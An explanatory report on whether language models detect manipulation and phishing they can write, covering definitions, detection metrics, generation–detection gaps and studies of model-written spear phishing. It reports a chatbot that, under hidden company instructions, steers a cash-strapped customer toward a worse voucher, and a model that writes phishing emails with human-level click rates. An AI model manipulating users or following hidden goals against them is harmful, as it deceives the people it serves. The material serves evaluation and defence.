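# Can language models recognize manipulative content they are able to produce?

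## What would it mean for a model to recognize manipulation?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write new text. People use them for letters, code and homework, but can also use them to write scam emails, propaganda, and sales pitches that exploit a customer's worries. The same models increasingly read and screen text for people, so it matters whether they recognize such content.

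Someone might ask a model for a persuasive email that will get a company's staff to log in to a new payroll page by Friday, and the model writes a good one. Someone then pastes the email into a new conversation with the same model and asks whether it looks suspicious. The model has the same training and abilities as before, but no memory of writing the email. It has only the text and the question, as it would with an email from a stranger.

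One verdict on one email is very little evidence of whether the copy can recognize manipulation. If it answers that the email looks fine, whether it has missed something depends on whether the payroll page is real, which nobody can tell from the email. If it answers "suspicious", it may have spotted a trick, or it may give that answer to every email with a deadline in it.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, phishing

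*Persuasion* here means any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, honest or not. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. *Deception* is causing someone to hold a false belief, through false statements or misleading true ones. *Phishing* is sending a message disguised as legitimate to get the reader to click, pay or reveal a secret. The definitions of phishing from NIST, the US standards institute, also center on a fraudulent request and a sender who poses as someone reputable.

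These categories overlap heavily. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one part of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. A charity that accurately describes what ten dollars buys is only persuading. A relative who says "after all I've done for you" may be manipulating without saying anything false. True statements can also deceive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Philosophers call a true statement meant to imply a falsehood a palter.

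Phishing need not sound manipulative. "The invoice you asked for is attached" contains no pressure or flattery, and the deception lies entirely in the false sender. A real bank's warning that an account will close tomorrow puts a lot of pressure on the customer, but it is not phishing.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into trickery, pressure, and influence that bypasses reason, and finds clear cases of manipulation that each one misses. It also finds cases that are hard to classify. For example, patients are more likely to agree to an operation when a surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, but it is unclear whether a surgeon who chooses the first wording is manipulating them.

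Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see, and Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably a prerequisite. But people ordinarily call guilt trips manipulative, even though most of them hide nothing. A detector that follows the covert definition should not flag these open guilt trips, while one that follows ordinary usage should. A model's score can therefore depend on which definition is used.

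A text on its own is also only an attempt at deception or manipulation. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that "deceive" is a success verb, so someone has been deceived only if they end up with a false belief. Detectors are meant to flag texts that are apt to deceive or manipulate, whether or not anyone falls for them.

### Why the right answers are uncertain

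To score a detector, researchers need to know which texts are manipulative. They usually ask people, and people disagree. For *MentalManip* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues had three annotators judge whether each of 4,000 movie dialogues contained mental manipulation. All three gave the same answer on 2,915 dialogues and disagreed on the rest, more than a quarter. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.596, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), by Jiang, Li and colleagues, annotators who labeled chatbot replies agreed well on whether a reply pushed an option but less well on whether it exploited the customer.

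People also differ a great deal in what they notice. In the user study behind *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants looked at chatbot responses containing eleven "dark patterns", meaning design tricks that steer users. They recognized about 7.5 of the eleven on average, but individual scores ranged from 2 to 11. Saying that a model recognizes manipulation as well as a human therefore means little unless we specify which human.

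Intent is another difficulty, because it often doesn't appear in the text. Jiang and colleagues describe an airline's assistant that advises a customer on whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The customer says that money is very tight. Without special instructions, the model recommends the refund in all 20 samples. When hidden instructions from the airline tell it to promote the voucher, it recommends the voucher and gives the customer's lack of money as the reason. Someone who reads only that reply can see that the advice is bad, but not whether the airline ordered it or the model made a mistake. Carroll and colleagues add that even with full access to a model, researchers have no agreed way to measure its intent.

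A model may also not know the reader's situation. The Phish Scale, a NIST method for rating how hard a phishing email is to spot, separates the cues in a message (typos, a generic greeting, a personal email address where a business one belongs) from the recipient's context. A request to pay an invoice is routine for someone in accounts but odd for a researcher, and a model that sees only the email has to guess who received it.

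Researchers have ways around these problems, but they have drawbacks. Researchers can keep only the texts on which the labelers agree, as Jiang and colleagues did for their detection tests, but this removes many of the hard cases and probably makes every detector look more accurate than it is. Or they can label texts by how they were made, counting anything a model wrote under instructions to manipulate as manipulative. This works only if the model followed the instructions, which someone has to check.

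### Being asked, noticing, and acting on it

Studies use the word "recognition" for different abilities, and a model can have one without another. The easiest to test is *labeling on request*, in which a researcher shows the model a text and asks whether it is manipulative. The fresh copy did this with the payroll email. But the question is itself a hint that the text may be manipulative, since people rarely ask whether an email is suspicious without a reason.

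*Noticing unprompted* is harder. The model comes across manipulative text while doing another task, and nobody has told it to look. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test of this kind from a company that makes a password manager. Eight models worked through thirty office scenarios with simulated email, web browsing and a password vault, and some of the emails were traps. The models' safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%. By comparison, Meller cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 caught 99.6% of phishing websites when asked directly.

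The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, opened a link to a fake login page, typed in the user's real password, and only then explained, correctly, that the address was a lookalike. It could recognize the trick, but did so too late. A 1,200-word guide to thinking about threats raised all eight models' scores to about 95% or higher, but the models were then no longer noticing threats unprompted, because they had been told to look for them.

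The scores reward refusing as well as warning, so a low score can mean either that the model missed the problem or that it noticed and carried on. Silence is similarly ambiguous. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers placed hints in models' prompts and read the reasoning that the models wrote out. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of cases, but when asked afterwards whether they had seen it, they said yes in 99.4%. Some of those answers may be mere agreement with a leading question, but the gap is too wide to assume that a model failed to notice something because it didn't mention it.

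Finally, recognizing manipulation can mean *applying the judgment to one's own conduct*. A model may label a request for a manipulative letter as harmful when asked to classify it, but write the letter when asked to write it. This is an *enforcement gap*. Researchers have to give the same model the same request in both forms to find one. A high score at labeling other people's emails is not evidence for or against such a gap.

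### Three comparisons and what each one needs

The question "Do models miss manipulation that models write?" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that answers one will usually not answer the others.

When a test compares how well judges detect model-written and human-written manipulation, the two sets of texts may differ in more than authorship. If the human texts are political tweets and the model's are vacuum cleaner advertisements, a difference in detection may come from the subject or genre. To avoid this, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, took passages that people had already labeled as persuasive, had four models rewrite each of them in several ways, and gave the originals and rewrites to the same judges with the same instructions. But they generated only persuasive texts, so the non-persuasive half of each test came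 from human writers, and a judge that associated machine-sounding prose with persuasion would seem better at detecting persuasion than it is. The judges were also looking for persuasion, which includes honest argument, so their scores don't measure how well they spot manipulation.

*A model's own text against other models' text.* Say that model A catches 60% of the manipulative texts it wrote and 80% of those that model B wrote. A looks blind to its own work. But suppose B also catches 60% of A's texts and 80% of its own. Then A's texts are just harder to catch, and it makes no difference who is looking. To tell these situations apart one needs the full grid, with every model judging every model's texts. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, analyzes grids like this from an experiment in which models chose between product, paper and film descriptions written by models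 and by people. The equation for each cell is

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

where y_ij is how often judge j picks the text of writer i over the human one, μ is the overall level, a_i is how appealing writer i's texts are to everybody, b_j is how much judge j likes model-written text in general, and e_ij is noise. The term γ enters only where writer and judge are the same model. In a full grid it equals the average of those own-text cells minus the average of all the others. Put detection rates in the cells instead of choices and γ estimates the *own-output effect*: the change in a model's detection performance when the text is its own, after allowing for how hard the text is and how good the detector is. In the example with A and B it is exactly zero. An effect would not have to come from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from others', since a model could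 simply have the same blind spot as a writer and as a reader.

Such effects may be small, and adding models to a study makes them easier to detect than adding texts does. Żatuchin calculates that a study of five models with 200 trials per cell has a 66% chance of detecting a premium of five percentage points. Increasing the trials to 3,000 per cell raises that chance to 85%, while using eight models with 200 trials per cell raises it to 86%.

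*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a less demanding control for studying a single judge. It takes cases where the judge favored its own bad answer and checks how strongly the same judge favors a similarly bad answer from another model of about the same ability. On hard questions, an unsure judge will favor some wrong answers regardless of who wrote them, so only the additional preference for its own wrong answers counts as favoring itself.

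*Success at producing versus detecting.* A model has a *generation–detection gap* when it is better at producing manipulation than at recognizing comparable manipulation. This comparison is the hardest to make properly because the two abilities are measured in different units. If a model's emails fool 30% of readers and the model flags 90% of those emails, these percentages don't show whether it is better at writing or detecting them. Comparing the model with experts on both tasks helps. If its emails fool as many people as an expert's do, but it catches fewer of them than an expert reader does, there is a meaningful gap.

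To count as successfully producing manipulation, a model must also influence people. Counting manipulative phrases is not enough to show this, as Akbulut and colleagues found in experiments with 10,101 participants. In conversations about public policy, a Google model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many participants they influenced.

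### Counting hits and false alarms

A *detector* here is any system that labels a text as manipulative or not. For example, a detector might read 1,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The *detection rate* is the share of manipulative texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. The two rates have to be read together, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Accuracy is even less informative alone, because this detector classifies 89% of the emails correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 90% correctly.

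The person who reads the alerts cares about how many of them are real. Here, 80 out of 170 are, or 47%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of this share and the detection rate, so it stays low if either of them is low. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.59 for this detector.

On 500 phishing emails and 500 harmless ones, the same detector still catches 80% of the phishing emails and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, but its F1 score rises to 0.84 because there are fewer harmless emails to flag by mistake. F1 scores from studies with different mixes of harmful and harmless content therefore can't be compared directly. A useful baseline is the F1 score a detector would get by flagging everything, which is 0.67 on an evenly split test and about 0.82 on the dialogues where all three *MentalManip* annotators agreed, more than two thirds of which are manipulative.

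Manipulation is usually rare outside the laboratory, and models raise many false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 over a large collection of movie dialogues, checked 1,378 that it had flagged as manipulative, and judged 914 of those flags to be wrong.

Many detectors give each text a score and flag those above a threshold. *AUROC* evaluates these detectors without fixing the threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random manipulative text above a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare manipulation is, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. But when manipulation is rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still flag mostly harmless texts.

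### Zero-shot judges and fine-tuned detectors

The fresh copy given the payroll email was a *zero-shot judge*, a general language model asked to label a text using instructions but no examples or extra training. A *fine-tuned detector* is a model, often a small one that can do nothing else, trained further on labeled examples of the content it should detect.

A zero-shot judge's accuracy shows how well a general model recognizes manipulation without training for the task, while a fine-tuned detector's accuracy shows whether the text contains cues a model can learn to use. Jiang and colleagues tested both on replies that pushed a customer toward an option. Half of the replies exploited something the customer had disclosed, so guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuned detectors were right about 79% of the time from the reply alone, and the best zero-shot judges about 62%, so the replies contained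 cues that the judges made little use of. The two kinds of detector can also differ in how often they raise false alarms. In the scam-detection experiments of *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), commercial models averaged a false-positive figure of 0.24, against 0.02 for fine-tuned ones.

Some of this advantage comes from learning what a particular group of researchers counts as manipulation, which a zero-shot judge has to infer from a sentence or two of instructions. Fine-tuned detectors can also do badly on material unlike their training examples, which is one reason Modzelewski and colleagues chose zero-shot judges.

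How well a model recognizes manipulation can depend heavily on its instructions. Jiang and colleagues took their labels from two general models, which checked each reply sentence by sentence for any use of the customer's situation as leverage. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, these labels matched theirs 96% of the time. The weak zero-shot judges had to answer a single question about the whole reply. A zero-shot judge's poor score may therefore be due as much to the question as to the model, though the comparison is not clean because the judges were different and mostly smaller models.

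## Why might writing and recognizing manipulation come apart?

A model that can write a convincing scam email may fail to recognize one, because it knows the email is a scam when writing it but has to work that out when reading. Such a failure would still be surprising, since the model has presumably learned what makes these emails work. Researchers have compared models' ability to produce and judge text mostly on ordinary tasks, such as summarizing and answering questions, with mixed results.

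### Why recognizing should be easier

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps half an hour to solve. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to language models. A model may be able to recognize flaws in its own answers that it failed to avoid, because recognizing an error may be easier than avoiding it. The paper compares this to the complexity classes P and NP, which are roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly and those whose solutions it can check quickly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that anything able to check answers can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each one. The difference between the two abilities is then how much work the search takes.

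Another reason judging is easier for language models is that a verdict is a single choice between "yes" and "no", while a text takes hundreds of choices in a row, and the difficulty compounds with each one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) makes this point and compares it to human memory, where picking a name from a list is a different task from recalling it.

The two abilities may also draw on the same knowledge. To write a message with false urgency on request, a model must have learned something about what false urgency looks like, and it could use that knowledge when reading. There is some evidence of this kind of sharing in reasoning problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them.

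This carries over to manipulation imperfectly. There are no exact rules for judging whether an email is manipulative, as there are for checking a sudoku. Writing a scam email also takes little searching, because many different emails would work and the writer needs only one.

### What the writer has and the reader lacks

In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the sender knows the message X, while the receiver must infer it from a signal Y. The receiver's remaining uncertainty, written H(X|Y), is zero only if each signal could have come from just one message. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) applies this to language in general. A writer chooses words to fit an intention, which the reader must then reconstruct from those words. The reader also has to deal with whatever text arrives, whereas a writer with no constraints can stick to what is easy. Peyrichou adds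 that writing under tight constraints can be as hard as reading or harder.

The instruction "write an email that gets staff to enter their passwords on our fake payroll page" includes the goal, the victims and the trick, but none of these has to appear in the email. A reader can recover less of the instruction from a more convincing email.

The sudoku argument has a serious weakness. Someone who checks a sudoku sees the same puzzle as the person who solved it, and a model that checks a summary usually gets the article too. But a model that screens email gets the message without the instructions used to write it.

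### What experiments on ordinary tasks found

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, compared three abilities on one scale: generating an answer, discriminating good answers from flawed ones, and critiquing an answer by naming its flaw. They trained models on all three, mainly for summaries of one aspect of a passage, and measured how much each kind of judging improved the writing. The model wrote two answers, and the researchers kept either the one its discriminator preferred or the one with the less serious flaw according to its critiques, which people had checked. Against an ordinary answer from the same model, a random pick wins half the time and a perfect pick wins 75% of the time.

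On every task that the models could do at all, their own discriminators improved the answers. Any judge better than chance would do this, so the result doesn't show that the models judged better than they wrote. Discriminating helped more than critiquing for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, but less for addition and reading comprehension. So on summaries the models could apparently detect flaws that they could not point out, and larger models showed the same gap. The study also tested summaries that people had written to mislead, and human labelers who saw a model's critiques found the planted flaws 50% more often. This is encouraging, but here both the labelers and the model could compare the summary with the original passage.

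A year later, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI proposed that models produce text better than they understand it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) states the hypothesis relative to people. Let g be performance at generating and u performance at understanding. For a task t, the claim is that

g(human, t) = g(model, t) implies u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

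where ε is some reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand the material considerably better than the model does. The proposed reason is that training rewards a model for reproducing expert-like text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, asking them to write an answer in one version of the task and to choose the right answer from several in the other. Crowdworkers did only the choosing. The human writing score came from ratings of the correctness of the human-written answers included with the datasets. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing, and on 7 both models did. On a news summarization dataset, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong options were off topic, but 19% of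 the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People did about equally well on both. The models also made mistakes about their own text. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

The name "paradox" can suggest more than the experiments found. Models understood less than people who write equally well, but they may still judge better than they write. In the image experiments, models chose the right image more accurately than they generated one. The researchers also assumed, without measuring it, that people answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly, and the experiments used GPT-4, which is long out of date. The result about subtle alternatives still suggests what to look for in tests of manipulation, since a judge that can separate phishing from newsletters may fail to separate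 phishing from real payroll notices.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts, including psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the requests to write an example and misclassified about 28% of the examples they were shown. They made fewer errors recognizing examples than writing them, but guessing would get half of the classifications right, so their accuracy was less than halfway between chance and perfect. For the psychological biases, the examples to classify were real posts from a Reddit forum, labeled by behavioral scientists. A model that can explain what a guilt trip is may likewise fail to recognize one in a message.

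*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) is the most direct recent test. Two models answered questions about a passage, and each then judged whether its own answer was correct. Both steps relied only on the passage, so a model couldn't do better at one by remembering facts from training. On three of four question sets (SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA), the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

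This result is worse for the judges than it sounds, because a judge that accepts every answer is right as often as the answers are. On those three sets, the models would have scored higher by approving everything. Their verdicts may still have helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 80 of these and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones. It scores 86%, less than the 90% it would get by accepting everything, but it rejects 60% of the wrong answers and only about 11% of the right ones. Harder questions may explain the exception, since they probably lead to more wrong answers, which lowers the score for approving everything.

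Bandyopadhyay also looked at attention, a measure of which parts of the input a model draws on as it writes. The models attended to the passage three to five times less when judging an answer than when writing one, and they hardly attended to the answer they were judging. Extra training didn't remove the imbalance. Training on answering made the models accept too many answers, and training on judging made their own answers worse. The last result is in tension with the finding that practice at self-verification improves reasoning, but the two abilities may overlap more when judging a solution means working through the problem again.

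Other comparisons are just as divided. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a first one. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß) found that many models were much better at judging whether language suits its context than at producing such language. Across 11 models and 21 tasks, *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues) found only a weak correlation between how well models generate and how well they judge. A model's skill at writing phishing emails is therefore poor evidence of its skill at catching them, and vice versa.

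### The limit on judging by text alone

Even an ideal judge would make mistakes if it saw only the text. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the limit for detectors of AI-written text, and the same mathematics applies to distinguishing manipulative messages from harmless ones.

Let h(x) be the share of harmless messages that consist of the text x, and m(x) the share of manipulative messages that do. Suppose that the two kinds are equally common, and that the detector has both sets of shares exactly right. When it sees x, its best guess is whichever kind produces x more often. Its accuracy is then

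½ Σ max(h(x), m(x))

summed over all possible texts. The larger of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b + |a − b|), and the shares of each kind add up to 1, so this becomes

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2, where TV = ½ Σ |h(x) − m(x)|

TV is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of the two kinds of message. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, in which case one can only guess which kind a message is, and 1 if no text occurs in both.

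Suppose there are only three types of message, and two scammers, a crude one and a careful one who imitates ordinary office mail.

| Message | Harmless | Crude scammer | Careful scammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches a document | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Asks the reader to log in | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Asks the reader to log in within the hour | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

For the crude scammer, the differences from harmless mail are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. Half their sum is the total variation distance (TV), 0.6, so the best possible accuracy is 80%. For the careful scammer, the differences are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, so TV is 0.1 and the best possible accuracy is 55%, barely better than a coin toss.

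At any threshold, a detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains. A detector that flags both kinds of login request catches 90% of the crude scammer's messages and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. If it flags only the urgent requests, it catches 60% of the crude scammer's messages and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Flagging both kinds catches 40% of the careful scammer's messages and still wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. AUROC is also limited to at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, according to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which is 92% for the crude scammer and 59.5% for the careful one.

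Having written scams can't make a model better than the ideal detector, which already knows exactly how often each text appears among scams and among honest messages. Writing scams could teach a model at most how often each text appears among scams, which could bring a mediocre detector closer to the ideal. Recognizing a message as its own wouldn't tell the model whether it is a scam, because the same model also writes payroll notices for honest employers, sometimes in the same words.

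Evidence beyond the text does help the detector. Suppose 95% of harmless messages come from a verified company address, but only 5% of the careful scammer's do. A detector that looks only at the address is then right 95% of the time, while one that looks only at the text of the same messages can be right at most 55% of the time. Other useful evidence includes facts, such as whether the payroll page belongs to the company, and stated goals, such as the instructions an airline gave its chatbot. Schnell adds that a detector that can ask questions can choose the ones most likely to distinguish manipulative messages from harmless ones, as an employee does by phoning the payroll office.

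Conversation history also adds evidence, but sometimes slowly. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that even a small TV grows toward 1 as a detector sees more independent samples from the same source. With two messages from the careful scammer, the best possible accuracy rises only from 55% to 56.5%, and reaching 80% takes roughly sixty messages. A real conversation could reveal more, since a scammer eventually has to ask for something.

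Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between real manipulative and non-manipulative messages, and it may be close to 1 for long ones. It also depends on what makes a message manipulative. If wording alone does, as it may with an open guilt trip or a threat, no text belongs to both groups and an ideal detector could be perfect. The limit on detection matters most for phishing and other deception, where the same sentence can be harmless from one sender and fraudulent from another.

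Research on lie detection may have reached a similar limit. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 automated classifiers that judged from text whether statements were truthful. Average accuracy was 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and large language models did no better than older methods. Scoring statements by hand reaches about 70%. If 74.4% were the most that the text allows, TV would be about 0.49. But poor data could produce the same ceiling, since only 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth could be fully verified.

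### What could cause a gap

Missing context is one possible cause of a generation–detection gap, and it affects every detector that reads only the text. Others would make a model do worse than the text allows. The ideal detector shows where two of them enter. When the two kinds of message aren't equally common, or one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the best rule is to flag x if

m(x)/h(x) > (harmless messages per manipulative one) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

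For the crude scammer, the ratio on the left is about 0.14 for attachments, 1.5 for login requests and 6 for urgent ones. A judge that assumes nine harmless messages for each manipulative one needs a ratio above 9, so it flags nothing. That assumption is sensible for an ordinary inbox, but it makes the judge score poorly on a test where half the messages are scams. Psychologists call people's tendency to presume honesty *truth bias*, and models may have something like it. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a center at the National University of Singapore, reports that most of 14 models checking feedback on faulty programs accepted it almost regardless of whether it was correct.

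A judge can also flag nothing because its threshold is too cautious. If it expects as many scams as harmless messages but treats a false accusation as nine times worse than a miss, it needs the same ratio of 9 to flag a message. Its flags would match those of the judge that presumes honesty, but asking each for a probability would distinguish them. For an urgent login request from the crude scammer, the judge that presumes honesty would put the chance of a scam at 40% and the cautious one at 86%.

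Finally, a model may use a manipulative tactic when writing but fail to notice it when reading. For example, it could learn to flatter from sales letters without learning that flattery can be a sign of manipulation.

| Cause | What it predicts | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Low AUROC, even for fine-tuned detectors and expert readers | The sender, the facts or the stated goal |
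| Presumed honesty | Few flags, low stated probabilities, possibly a good AUROC | Telling the judge how common manipulation is |
| Cautious threshold | Few flags, but high stated probabilities for the right texts | Flagging at a lower probability |
| Blind spot | Misses concentrated on certain tactics, which other detectors catch | Examples of those tactics, or a different judge |

Of these, a blind spot is the most likely to produce an own-output effect, but only if the model uses the tactics it overlooks more often than other models use them. If all models overlook the same tactics, they all miss the same texts, so there is no own-output effect even when every model judges every model's writing. Finding those texts then takes people or a fine-tuned detector.

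## Do models detect phishing as well as they write it?

To test both abilities, researchers can send people phishing emails that a model wrote and count the clicks, then show such emails to a model and count how many it flags. A team led by the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding did both in 2023 and again in 2024. The models they tested are long out of date, but newer studies have many of the same measurement problems.

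### Two early experiments

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, sent each of 112 volunteers one of four fake offers of a Starbucks gift card. Between 30% and 44% clicked on the version written by GPT-4, depending on whether people who never responded are counted. A version the researchers wrote by hand, following rules for exploiting mental shortcuts, did better, with 69% to 79% clicking.

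Four chatbots each read only 20 emails, four from each of five categories. When the researchers asked what the intent of an email was, Claude identified one of the four phishing emails that GPT-4 had written. When they asked how likely it was that the email was suspicious, Claude flagged all four. The increase from 25% to 100% is a difference of only three emails, and the researchers call their detection figures only an indication. Asking how suspicious an email is can also cause false alarms. When the researchers repeated the question to Google's chatbot Bard, its estimate often rose by 10 to 20 percentage points each time, and eventually reached 100% even for harmless emails.

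A year later the team automated the whole process in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. Their tool looked up public information about each target, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. They randomly divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a reworked piece of ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for Claude's emails, and 56% for Claude's emails with a person checking them.

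These results show that Claude could write effective phishing emails, but they are weak evidence that it matched the experts. With about 25 people per group, the true click rate for Claude's emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%, and the true difference between Claude and the experts could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction. Their tasks also differed, since the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while Claude wrote one for each person. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake stretched the link over 25 extra words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, so the mistake may have raised the experts' click rate.

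Click rates also depend heavily on the audience and the offer. The control email advertised a $320 workshop, while the experts' email offered a research position. When Heiding later worked with Reuters journalists on *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, only about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on emails chatbots wrote.

In the 2024 detection test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 381 emails and estimated how likely each was to be suspicious. With estimates above 50% counted as flags, it caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged no harmless ones. All ten emails it missed were ordinary phishing, of which it caught only 81%.

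| Emails | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude for the trial, about half with a person checking | 51 | 51 |
| Written by Claude for invented people | 50 | 50 |
| Written by four other models for invented people | 200 | 200 |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 9 |
| Ordinary phishing from public collections and an inbox | 53 | 43 |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0 |

Oddly, the everyday phishing was the hardest to catch, possibly because some of it came from a 2007 collection that mixes phishing with spam. A few of the "misses" may therefore have been advertisements. Claude could also see the sender's address and often cited the sender when explaining its suspicion, so its score reflects more than the wording. The emails were not easy for every model, and GPT-4o did far worse on them.

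### Clicks and flags are on different scales

The 54% click rate for Claude's phishing emails can't be compared directly with its 97% detection rate, because the participants were going through their inboxes without warning, while Claude was asked about suspicion.

Participants who didn't click hadn't necessarily detected the phishing, either. Judging by the percentages, 44 of the 101 participants clicked. Of the other 57, 16 claimed their gift card or donation within a week, which was the study's only sign that a non-clicker was active. The remaining 41 may have spotted the trick or never opened the email.

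The study also can't compare Claude with experts on both tasks, because no expert took the detection test. Claude wrote phishing emails about as well as the experts, though with wide margins of error, and it caught all nine of the experts' emails. These results can't establish a gap between generation and detection in either direction.

### How little 18 harmless emails can show

Zero false positives sounds excellent, but Claude had only 18 chances to make one. If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets 18 harmless emails right is

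(1 − f)^18

This chance falls to 5% when f = 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or about 15.3%. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of harmless mail would therefore pass this test about one time in twenty. With a one-sided 95% bound, the result is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 15%.

The difference matters because most mail is harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails are phishing. A detector with Claude's detection rate catches about 97 of them. At a false-positive rate of 15.3%, it also flags about 1,518 of the 9,900 harmless emails, so only 6% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share p of mail is phishing and d is the detection rate, the share of flags that are correct is

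pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula with p = 1% and d = 97.25%. The last column shows how many harmless emails a detector would have to classify without a mistake to rule out a higher false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Harmless emails needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | 6% | 18 |
| 5% | 16% | 59 |
| 1% | 50% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 2,995 |

The 15.3% is a worst case, and Claude's real rate was probably lower. But a test would need about 3,000 harmless emails to show that a detector is accurate enough for nine in ten of its warnings to be correct. The 2024 test included far too few, though it had more than enough phishing emails.

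### Larger tests since then

Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, built a much larger test by having a language model rewrite each of 3,300 real emails in six ways, for a total of 23,100 emails labeled as phishing, spam or valid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabeled only 33 phishing emails as valid, but 398 valid emails as phishing. If about a third of the emails were valid, that is a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. Qwen-2.5-72B, an older open model, mislabeled 1,190 phishing emails as valid, but only 29 valid emails as phishing.

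When the models also saw the sender, links and attachment names, Gemini's errors fell to 13 phishing emails accepted as valid and 215 valid emails flagged as phishing. This improvement is partly an artifact, because the clues in real emails will not always be as clear as they were here. A model had invented many of the addresses and links, under rules that gave phishing emails look-alike or made-up domains and allowed valid emails to use real company domains.

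Some labels were also wrong. With the extra information, Gemini classified one "phishing" email from a well-known phishing collection as valid in all seven versions. The researchers found that it was a real inquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. When a detector makes only a few dozen mistakes in thousands of emails, labeling errors like this can noticeably affect its measured accuracy.

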